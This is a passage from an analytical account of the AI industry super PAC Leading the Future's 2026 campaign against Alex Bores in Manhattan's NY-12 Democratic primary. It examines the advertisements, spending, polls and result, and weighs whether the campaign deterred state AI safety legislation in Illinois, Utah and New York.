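Leading the Future had a recent example to follow in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, by Piper's account, Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York. All three lost, and Piper thought the campaigns had probably made many other candidates very hesitant to propose rules the industry disliked. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) described AI donors as "closely tracking" the crypto industry's approach, and counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money as well as Leading the Future's.

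Congress soon became friendlier to crypto. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which the industry had wanted. The act was the first major federal law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In the Senate, 18 Democrats voted for it. The House also passed a broader bill on crypto markets that July.

It is hard to say how much of this was deterrence. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and Trump supported the crypto industry. Brown had chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles crypto legislation, so removing him changed policy directly, even if it scared no one else. Fairshake had also helped elect candidates who already agreed with it. Some of the Democrats who voted for the GENIUS Act may have feared becoming the next Brown, while others may have wanted the industry's money or thought stablecoins needed a law.

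The defeats may also have had other causes. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Trump won by about 11 points, and Porter finished well behind two other candidates. Other politicians may not have taken this into account, and a group can build a reputation on victories it did not cause if people believe it caused them.

Piper's objection that voters care much more about AI than about crypto fits Chamon and Kaplan's model. In it, a candidate makes concessions to an industry until the votes lost by siding with it equal the votes that its threatened spending would take away. If voters care more about the issue, the candidate concedes less in response to the same threat.

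It is less certain whether voters care enough about AI. NOTUS cited a Pew survey that found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about the growing use of AI. But the issue ranked low in the Blue Rose Research poll, which suggests many legislators could still drop an AI bill without losing an election over it.

Axios observed after the June primaries that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Fairshake could spend $40 million in Ohio without causing a national argument about crypto, but Leading the Future's campaign in Manhattan gave reporters a reason to explain the RAISE Act to people who might never have heard of it.

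### Evidence of intent

Other legislators might take the attack on Bores as a warning even if Leading the Future only wanted to keep him out of Congress. The group's own statements provide some of the evidence on whether it meant to warn them.

When it announced the campaign against Bores, the group also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country", Politico reported. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot of midterms* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, attributed the statement to the heads of the super PAC. They had told other politicians, in writing, that more attacks would follow. The word "policymakers" also covers people who were not running for Congress.

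This falls short of an admission, because Leading the Future did not write, in the passages that reporters quoted, that defeating Bores would stop others from proposing AI laws. Any political group that opposes certain policies is likely to oppose several of their supporters, and it may simply want to beat each one.

Leading the Future's publicity suggests that it may have wanted to warn other lawmakers. Bores wrote that he first heard of the plan by telephone on 16 November, the day before the announcement, and that the group had pledged "millions". Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million. If the group had wanted only to beat Bores, it would have had a reason to keep its budget quiet, because he could use the number to raise money, and he did. Publicizing a large budget is more useful for impressing people elsewhere. But the group may also have done so to frighten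 off Bores's donors, attract new donors of its own or persuade him to leave the race.

In *The Nation*, Bores said the super PAC's founders had publicly stated that they wanted to "make an example" of him to deter others from regulating AI. Such a statement from Zac Moffatt or Josh Vlasto would settle whether the attack was meant as a warning, but Bores did not say which of them made it, or when or where. His campaign used almost the same sentence in its material, also without a source.

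There is no known direct quotation of either man using the phrase, and the attribution can be traced only to Bores and his campaign. The quoted parts of the November statement do not mention making an example of anyone. Chris Larsen's remark about threats to "make examples of candidates" also came from Bores's side.

The founders may have used the words in an interview or at a public event that later accounts did not cite. Or someone in the campaign may have summarised the group's promise to pursue other politicians, and people repeating the summary may have added quotation marks. Bores had a reason to prefer the stronger wording, because it let him present voting for him as a vote against intimidation. It also spread the threat, since fundraising appeals that warned of a "chilling effect" in statehouses reminded the people who worked there that they might be next.

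## The advertisements, the spending and the primary result

Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, attacked Bores over the RAISE Act in December 2025 and over his work at Palantir from January 2026. By June it was also attacking him over Anthropic's support for him. It spent about $8 million in all, and outside groups supporting him spent more than twice as much. He lost the primary to Lasher by 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000.

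### The December advertisement

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing the first advertisement, which was 42 seconds long, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). It showed Bores's face in front of the state capitol in Albany, with ominous music. Think Big claimed that his bill "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would CRUSH innovation".

The same advertisement linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and major funder of effective altruism who went to prison for fraud. It showed a *New York Times* story about the fundraiser Bores had co-hosted for Governor Hochul, which supporters of effective altruism had attended, followed by a shot of Bankman-Fried in prison in an orange jumpsuit. Think Big then asked viewers whether the two men were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids". "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit,"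 Josh Vlasto said of Bankman-Fried in the Politico Magazine article *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*.

The connection was thin. Some guests at the fundraiser belonged to a movement that Bankman-Fried had once funded, but police arrested him in December 2022, weeks before Bores took his seat in the Assembly.

Before the advertisements appeared, Bores told Politico Magazine he was sure the group would not attack him over AI "because they're in the wrong." *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later claimed that the attack advertisements did not mention AI safety. That was true of the Palantir advertisement but not of the first one, which was mostly about his AI bill.

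### Palantir and immigration enforcement

About six weeks later, Think Big released a 30-second advertisement on television and online and reported spending $326,000 on it. Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". At the time, immigration raids were leading the news, and federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," Vlasto told Politico Magazine.

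Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that weekend, accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". The campaign also complained that Think Big had bought the airtime late on a Friday, leaving stations no chance to withdraw the advertisement before Monday. It wrote to the stations too, which can refuse a super PAC's advertisements, although federal law stops them from censoring a candidate's own. When City & State reported on the dispute, Think Big was standing by its claims, and it was unclear whether any station would refuse the advertisement.

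The advertisement conflated Palantir's work with Bores's own. His years there overlapped with its ICE contract, so he was paid by a company that worked for ICE. But that does not show that he built or sold anything for the agency, and he denies doing so. His campaign also denied that a 2018 patent listing him as an inventor was connected to work he did for ICE, saying Palantir had used the software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department.

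Vlasto replied by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and calling on him to disclose which products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them for ICE. If the group did not know the answers, it had weak grounds for saying on television that he had built ICE's technology.

The hypocrisy charge was awkward for Leading the Future because Joe Lonsdale, one of its early backers, had co-founded Palantir and supported Trump. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, not Think Big. Citation Needed lists only $250,000 in contributions to American Mission, so if Vlasto was right, Lonsdale gave at most $250,000, far less than the Brockmans' $25 million. His money probably did not pay for the attack on Bores. But the network had publicized his support at its launch, and Bores could fairly point out that a Palantir founder was backing a group that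 condemned him for having worked there.

Leading the Future returned to the subject at the start of February with a social media advertisement about Palantir employees who had donated to Bores. By the first televised debate, on 4 June, Think Big was running another advertisement that called him "bought and sold" (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*). Three of the five commercials in one break during the debate were about Bores.

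### Billen's reading of the first two advertisements

Adam Billen of Encode AI thought the first two advertisements worked together, with the one about the RAISE Act showing other politicians the offence, regulating AI, and the one about Palantir showing them the punishment. He told Politico Magazine that Leading the Future's goal was "not actually to kill Alex's race". Alyssa Cass, who worked for Bores, told The New Republic that the group wanted members of Congress to think regulating AI would lead to "complete political destruction".

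A simpler explanation is that Leading the Future began with its real complaint and then switched to an attack more likely to sway voters. Vlasto said the group runs whatever campaign is most effective, and by late January immigration enforcement was a far better subject than AI for an attack on a Manhattan Democrat. The group already knew in December that Bores had worked at Palantir, but it could not have foreseen how much more the issue would matter to voters after the deaths in Minneapolis.

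The group called its December advertisement part of an "opening phase", so it planned more than one from the start. That fits Billen's account, but most campaigns with millions to spend plan several advertisements. The December advertisement's attack on the RAISE Act is better evidence for him, because the bill was popular in New York and attacking it was a poor way to win votes there. But Hochul had not yet decided on the bill, and the group may have been trying to influence her.

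Later spending counts against Billen's claim that the group did not care about beating Bores. Think Big had spent about $1.3 million by mid-February, after both advertisements had run. If it had wanted only to show other politicians what it would punish and how, it could have stopped there. Instead, it spent nearly $7 million more, most of it in the last six weeks of the race.

The simpler explanation therefore accounts better for the ads Think Big aired. Billen may still be right about how the sequence of events looked to legislators in other states, who could have drawn the same lesson whether or not anyone planned it.

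### The advertisement for Chris Gober

Alongside its December attack on Bores, Leading the Future released an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open House seat near Austin, Texas. Gober had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC. He promised on his campaign website to ensure "America's AI dominance", but he had little record on AI.

The advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune. It did not mention AI, and the closest it came was a promise of technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 on airtime for the advertisement. By late February, it had spent $747,000 in all on Gober, who won the Republican nomination.

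Politico Magazine described the Texas advertisement as the carrot and the New York one as the stick. Vlasto said the group wanted to provide an "initial contrast" with Bores's policy. Few Manhattan voters would have seen an advertisement for a Texas Republican, and few Texans knew who Bores was, so the contrast would have been visible mainly to people who follow national politics, including other candidates. Vlasto's remark therefore supports the idea that the group had an audience beyond the two districts.

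Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, gave The Texas Tribune a different explanation for such spending. He thought AI super PACs were trying to "elect kindred spirits" rather than change anyone's mind. That fits Gober, who had already taken a position the group liked. But other candidates could see that a few lines about AI on a website might help attract hundreds of thousands of dollars.

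The two advertisements also show how differently the network addressed each party. That winter, it told Texas Republicans that Gober was a loyal Trump supporter and told Manhattan Democrats that Bores had helped to carry out deportations. Its spending also had more effect in Texas, where American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising that supported Gober in his primary and no rival AI group ran a comparable campaign against him. In NY-12, Think Big's opponents were outspending it by more than two to one by the end.

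### How much each side spent

Leading the Future pledged at least $10 million to defeat Bores. It spent $8.15 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of The Verge's report on FEC data. Citation Needed gives $8.2 million, more than a fifth of everything the network spent on the 2026 elections. A week before the primary, Bores wrote an article whose headline, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, used the pledged amount.

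Reported totals for the spending against Bores differ mainly because reporters counted on different dates. AIChief's *AI tried to bury him now everyone knows his name* reported $2.4 million in May. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million around the start of June. In The American Prospect, Wimbish reported $7.6 million after early voting had begun. The group therefore spent about half of the money in the last three weeks, when voters were paying most attention and it had seen that Bores might win.

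Spending for Bores started later and grew faster. He bought no advertising himself until 11 May, almost seven months after entering the race. Public First's network had begun supporting him in February with an advertisement about "right-wing billionaires" who thought they could buy the seat. Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million in spending for him around the start of June. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million and Chris Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million.

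Spending in support of Bores reached a final total of $19.26 million. Politico counted about $12 million from Public First's network. If Larsen spent what he had pledged, other groups supplied roughly $3.8 million. One was Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by teachers' unions, the left-wing Working Families Party and individual donors, including technology workers. It spent $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires opposing Bores. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn Leading the Future's spending "from an asset to a liability".

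On primary day, Leading the Future claimed to The New Republic that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million through five "dark-money super PACs". That figure is higher than the FEC total and may include costs or commitments that the FEC total left out.

Rogelberg's description of the combined $27 million as money spent by Anthropic and OpenAI is a simplification. OpenAI denies funding super PACs, and the unions behind Guardrails Alliance were not acting for Anthropic. Together, the AI groups and their allies spent about $254 for every vote cast.

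Rogelberg reported that Michael Bloomberg, Lasher's former employer, contributed $10 million to support him, almost certainly through an outside group. Subtracting the $8 million spent against Bores from the $19 million spent for him leaves about $11 million, close to Bloomberg's contribution. Neither man had an overwhelming advantage in outside money, although a dollar of attack advertising does not necessarily cancel a dollar of support.

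### The polls

Nathan Calvin claimed that Bores was in single digits before Leading the Future became involved. No published poll can confirm this, because the earliest was taken in early February 2026, three months after the group named Bores as its first target. That poll, by Schoen Cooperman Research, found him at 9%. By then, Think Big's first two advertisements were already out.

Several polls had sponsors with an interest in the race. Dream NYC, a group that supported Bores, released Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), according to *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*. George Conway's campaign paid for GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). Hart Research did not name a sponsor in its *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), but it asked voters whether they had recently heard about Bores and did not ask this about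 any other candidate. The television station PIX11 sponsored Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026). AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, commissioned a Siena poll of voters aged 50 and over.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
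| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling, for Dream NYC | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson, for PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June | Siena, for AARP (aged 50 and over) | 416 | 21% | 32% | – | – | – |
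| **23 June** | **Primary result** | **107,890 votes** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | **6.1%** | **–** |

At the end of February, Public Policy Polling put Bores at 20% and GQR put him at 11% in almost the same week, a gap larger than GQR's 4.4-point margin of error. City & State's *Poll* (2026) noted that GQR had told voters nothing about the candidates, so its results probably measured mostly name recognition, which would have helped Schlossberg, a Kennedy, and Conway, a familiar critic of Trump. Public Policy Polling did not describe the candidates either, so this does not explain the gap. Neither poll is a firm measure of Bores's support, because their sponsors were on opposite sides and about a third of voters were undecided.

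In Hart's March poll, 54% of voters knew enough about Bores to rate him, compared with 43% for Lasher. Both men had positive ratings from 37% of voters, but 17% viewed Bores negatively and only 6% viewed Lasher that way. Public Policy Polling had found the same pattern two weeks earlier, with 25% favourable to each man and 19% unfavourable to Bores against 9% for Lasher. In both polls, more voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, and his higher negative ratings accounted for the whole difference.

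Think Big's advertisements are the most likely cause. In Public Policy Polling's survey, 56% said what they had recently heard about Bores was mostly negative, and 9% said mostly positive. His ratings were worst among people over 65, who watch the most television. In that group, 15% viewed him favourably and 26% unfavourably, compared with 40% and 10% among voters aged 45 and under.

Yet Bores led Lasher in both polls. In a field of eight, he could win without being widely liked if enough voters were enthusiastic about him. Hart found that 56% of Bores's supporters backed him strongly, compared with 46% of Lasher's. Among voters who knew all four leading candidates, Bores had 38% and Lasher 24%. Those voters were probably unusually interested in politics, so this does not mean Bores would have won if everyone had known the candidates equally well.

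### The result

Lasher received 41,940 votes, Bores 37,637 and Schlossberg 11,719. Early reports gave slightly different figures; The Information, for example, put Lasher's margin over Bores at 5,000 votes.

Lasher won comfortably on the Upper West Side, his base. He also won many precincts on the Upper East Side that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards, which matches the age gap in the February poll. Emerson had also found that men preferred Bores by 27% to 19%, while women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. Women were a majority of likely voters in both the February and March polls.

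### Did the attacks beat Bores?

The margin was small enough for the attacks to have decided the race. If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, about one voter in fifty, Bores would have won. An $8 million campaign could plausibly have changed that many votes, especially among older voters on the Upper East Side. The polls from February and March suggest that the campaign had already damaged Bores's reputation there when Think Big had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total.

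But the attacks also brought Bores help from Larsen and Public First. Without the attacks, he would probably have had much less than $19 million in outside support. Their full effect therefore includes both the votes he lost because of Think Big's advertisements and the votes he gained from his defenders' advertisements.

### Did they make him a contender?

Many journalists thought the attacks had helped Bores. Nguyen wrote in May that people had "actually heard of him" because of the AI-funded attacks, and WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* suggested that his opponents had helped a "once obscure candidate" by attacking first. His campaign told supporters that Leading the Future had made an example of him, but not in the way it intended. Bores had become a leading candidate and the subject of a New York Magazine cover story before he bought any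 advertising.

Lasher's rise is a reason to doubt part of this account, because a well-connected assemblyman could evidently gain a lot of support in this race without Leading the Future's attacks. Lasher was at 8% in the same February poll that had Bores at 9%, and he finished four points ahead of Bores with no AI super PAC attacking him. Both men gained as undecided voters made up their minds and as Schlossberg and Conway fell from a combined 39% in that poll to 17%.

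Bores also had strengths. By the end of 2025 he had raised more than $2.2 million to Lasher's $1.4 million, although he had used the super PAC's threat against him to attract donations. City & State reported in March that political insiders widely considered both assemblymen front-runners because of their experience and connections. Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades, endorsed Bores, and so did several large unions.

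Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, told Politico Magazine that being named as a target had raised Bores "above the field". But he thought the attention would be a net negative if Leading the Future spent $2 million on advertisements and Bores lost. The group spent four times that much and Bores lost, though he might have lost by more if it had ignored him. The attack probably made him better known nationally and brought him money, but the polls do not show that it made Manhattan voters like him.

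### Lasher's advantages and resentment of AI money

Lasher would have been a strong opponent even if no AI group had entered the race. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) called him "establishment-backed", and he had the support of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. Two candidates who withdrew, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, also endorsed him. The district's recent history favoured him too. When redistricting forced Nadler and Maloney into the same primary in 2022, Nadler, whose base was on the West Side, beat Maloney, whose base was on the East Side. Four years later, Nadler backed Lasher and Maloney backed Bores. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win.

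Money on both sides may also have hurt Bores. Lasher and Schlossberg used his support from Anthropic and Larsen against him. Even Green, whose group was helping Bores, told Wimbish that Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands". Lasher's rejection of both companies on election night suggests he thought voters were tired of them. No published poll included a question on whether the spending had changed anyone's vote, so the size of this effect is unknown.

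Lasher's endorsements, his base on the West Side and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain a four-point win. Think Big's advertisements probably lost Bores some votes, possibly the few thousand he needed to win. But Bores had started the year level with Lasher, each with under 10% support, and the attack also brought him much of the money that kept him competitive.

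## How other lawmakers responded

Some lawmakers said the attack on Bores frightened them, and Democratic consultants advised candidates not to provoke the AI industry. But no legislator appears to have said publicly that they dropped or softened a bill because of the super PAC. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed a law requiring the outside audits that New York had abandoned. Most other states with similar bills did not pass them. The Trump administration was also pressing states not to regulate AI during those months, so it is hard to tell how much Leading the Future affected those outcomes.

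### What lawmakers said

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, belongs to a loose group of some 20 state legislators who specialise in technology. They compare the wording of bills and tell each other which arguments industry lobbyists are using in their capitals. "A bunch of us are watching Alex's race for sure," she said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. She called the situation "terrifying" and said the group was "pretty nervous". She also said industry pressure had made the legislators want to help each other.

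So news of the attack had reached the people most likely to write the next AI bills. Priestley was running for the state Senate, so she also had something to lose. But she did not say that anyone in the group had dropped a bill, and frightened legislators who share their drafts may write more bills than they would alone.

A week before the primary, Bores wrote in *The Nation* that Democratic leaders in Congress had "already told competitive candidates to steer clear of talking about AI". He did not name the leaders or the candidates. A Financial Times article from the spring, *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, supports part of his claim. It reported that top party consultants had advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which people close to four campaigns confirmed. It did not report an instruction from Democratic leaders in Congress.

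The consultants gave this advice even though the party's internal polling showed wide support for tougher AI rules, so they were probably worried about the money rather than the voters. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who works for the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, told the Financial Times he saw a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He said a candidate gains little from a subject that might bring $20 million of hostile spending into the race, so saying nothing is often easier. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for Democrats around the country, agreed that corporate money has this effect on both parties. Alyssa Cass, who worked for Bores, called it "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground".

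The newspaper's analysis found only a handful of Democrats besides Bores who had made AI a central issue, including Scott Wiener in California and two Senate candidates in Michigan, Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed. Fear may explain why there were so few, but so may disagreement among Democrats about AI. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a split in January between those who wanted to challenge technology billionaires and those who preferred a friendlier approach to innovation. Candidates in close races might also have stayed quiet because voters cared more about prices. All of this evidence concerns what congressional candidates said in their campaigns, which is a poor guide to what state legislators put in their bills.

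Days after Bores's defeat, El-Sayed published a plan that went much further than the RAISE Act. It called for a federal agency to evaluate models before release and for publicly chosen majorities on the boards of AI companies. Asked in The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* whether he feared retaliation, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" A pro-Israel super PAC had already spent over $2 million to help one of his opponents, and he was campaigning against money in politics, so opposition from another super PAC would have hurt him less than it would hurt most candidates.

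Advocates of regulation disagreed about how Bores's defeat had affected other politicians. In an article on Encode AI's website, the group's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Leading the Future had been "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians no longer seemed to fear it afterwards. He credited the money that rival groups had spent on Bores. An opinion article in Common Dreams by campaigners from Guardrails warned that Leading the Future's approach "may be working", citing Bores's loss and some victories in Arizona for candidates the super PAC supported. Election results cannot show whether other politicians changed their behaviour, and Calvin had an interest in telling legislators that it was safe to regulate AI.

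### Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah

The best-documented case of outside pressure stopping a state AI safety bill in 2026 involved the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for safety and for protecting children. It would also have imposed civil penalties and protected employees who reported safety concerns. PYMNTS compared the bill to the RAISE Act and noted its unanimous support in committee.

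On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo about the bill. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda", without saying which parts were wrong. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but the public radio station KUER (2026) reported that he did not explain them when asked.

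Fiefia still argued for the bill on the House floor and described a teenager who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill (set it aside), and Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that it never received a final vote. Narrower Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, according to News From The States.

In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia blamed the memo and did not mention a super PAC. Utah's Republican leaders may have had other doubts about the bill, but the timing and the earlier unanimous vote make the White House by far the most likely reason it failed.

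On 3 March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states signed a public letter asking Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that his executive order had exempted some kinds of state AI law. Their willingness to publicly oppose a president of their own party suggests they are not easily intimidated, though signing a letter with 50 others is safer than sponsoring a bill.

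Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign. Axios reported that he won in the June primaries, on the same day that Bores lost. He said he would keep working on AI: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic". One race in Utah is weak evidence for that, and Axios did not report any spending against Fiefia comparable to the $8 million against Bores. But Fiefia won as a Republican in a Republican state after defying both the industry and the White House.

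### Bills introduced and passed in 2026

Legislators across all 50 states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2026 they introduced more than 1,500 in 45 states, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. The two counts may use different definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, also told the Associated Press that the number had risen and that Republicans had introduced some of the additional bills (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

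*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

Most of these bills are about subjects such as chatbots, health insurance and deepfakes, and few address the catastrophic risks covered by the RAISE Act. Each session has "only a handful" of safety bills for the most advanced models, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tracks a broader category in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*. On 3 March the tracker listed 13 active entries, in ten states, with rules specifically for foundation, frontier or general-purpose models.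 Some dated from 2025, before Leading the Future had a target.

The IAPP found that six states had introduced bills on catastrophic risk in 2026 and that most of the bills went beyond the California and New York laws. This suggests that the attack on Bores did not make their sponsors cautious. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, a March paper opposing such laws, criticized their spread.

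Very few of them became law:

| State and bill | Main duties for large developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Safety framework, incident reports and a yearly outside audit | Signed in July 2026 |
| **Utah HB 286** | Safety and child-protection plans, protection for whistleblowers | Set aside by the House after the White House memo |
| **Michigan HB 4668** | Safety plan and an outside audit | Not close to passing in June 2026 |
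| **Massachusetts S 2630** | Safety plan, and disclosure of any outside audit | At an early stage in June 2026 |
| **Connecticut** | Protection for whistleblowers | Enacted, without the risk assessments and incident reports required elsewhere |

The tracker also listed bills in Nebraska, Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still named only California, New York and Illinois as states with laws overseeing frontier AI.

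Most bills fail in any year, and about 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. At that rate, one or two of the 13 entries on the March tracker would have become law. In fact, Illinois passed a full law and Connecticut passed a small part of one. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure includes many uncontroversial bills, but the number of safety laws in 2026 is about what one would expect if nobody had attacked Bores.

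The strictest bills also began failing too early for Leading the Future to be the cause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states had repeatedly rejected the heaviest rules and passed lighter ones close to what companies already did. Before the super PAC launched, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the RAISE Act had lost its audits after what CSIS called "fierce opposition".

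### Illinois

Illinois was one of the first four states where Leading the Future said it would work, so its bill is the most important test of the group's warning to other lawmakers. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, filed the bill, which covers frontier models and chatbots, on 3 February 2026. This was 11 weeks after the group named Bores, and Think Big had already released its advertisements about the RAISE Act and Palantir. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) included outside audits, civil penalties and whistleblower protections.

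In May, as part of a package of eight bills, she put forward a revised version, SB 315, which kept the audits. "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," she told Capitol News Illinois. The House passed the bill 110–0. When the Associated Press asked about Trump's threats against states with AI laws, she answered, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, 13 days after Bores lost. He said Congress and the president should have passed something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

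By then, however, the companies the bill would regulate supported it. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315 throughout its passage. OpenAI had opposed similar bills, but it now called the Illinois approach a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to aim for such a standard. An Illinois legislator voting for SB 315 in May therefore had little reason to expect an attack from a super PAC whose largest donors included OpenAI's president.

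Edly-Allen's February filing is better evidence against deterrence than the unanimous vote in May, because it came before the companies supported SB 315. But she was a determined sponsor, and her filing doesn't show how 20 less committed sponsors would have behaved.

The sponsors of the existing laws also stayed active. Around September 2026, Wiener, Bores, Gounardes, Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, who led SB 315 in the Illinois House, signed a call for AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In May, while Think Big was still advertising against Bores, Gounardes had introduced his bill to restore outside checks in New York. But all five had already taken the risk of leading an AI safety bill, so they were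 the legislators least likely to be deterred.

### Did the campaign influence Hochul?

Hochul secured the rewrite of the RAISE Act about a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, so the group's campaign against him may have contributed. She faced re-election in 2026 and had just seen a group with $100 million threaten policymakers as well as candidates. But she has not publicly connected her changes to the super PAC, and there are simpler explanations.

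Rumours that Hochul might weaken the bill were already circulating before the December advertisement, so it cannot have given her the idea. Think Big also spent nearly $120,000 on it, a very small sum to use against a governor, who has to reach voters statewide. The November announcement could have mattered more, since it came earlier and involved a much larger threat, but that money was for a congressional race in Manhattan in which Hochul was not running.

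Hochul's choice of California's law as the model also suggests another motive. If she had only wanted to satisfy Leading the Future, she could have vetoed the bill, since the group objected to states making their own AI rules. Copying California let her sign a popular bill while answering the complaint that companies would face different rules in different states. Technology companies and trade groups that lobbied in Albany made the same complaint as Leading the Future, so even if it persuaded Hochul, it is unclear whose lobbying did so.

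Direct lobbying had already helped soften the bill before the super PAC existed, and Bores wrote of "furious pushback from the industry" and a clash with Hochul's office. Bores and Gounardes did not seem intimidated by the super PAC's attack on Bores, since they won concessions from Hochul while it was under way.

Ordinary lobbying and the wish to match California are enough to explain what Hochul did. The campaign against Bores might have made her somewhat firmer in the negotiations, but it would have added only a little to the pressure she was already under. The president had also just threatened states that regulated AI.

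### Pressure from Washington

The federal government's campaign against state AI laws entered its most active phase within days of the attack on Bores. On 20 November 2025, three days after Leading the Future named him as a target, Senator Markey's office (2025) warned Democrats that the industry was trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump had endorsed the idea, although the Senate had voted 99–1 against a similar ban that summer. The attempt to add the ban to the defence bill also failed.

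Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with the policy. The order made exceptions for some subjects, including child safety and data centres. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws. The administration cited the RAISE Act as an example of a "woke" state law, according to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

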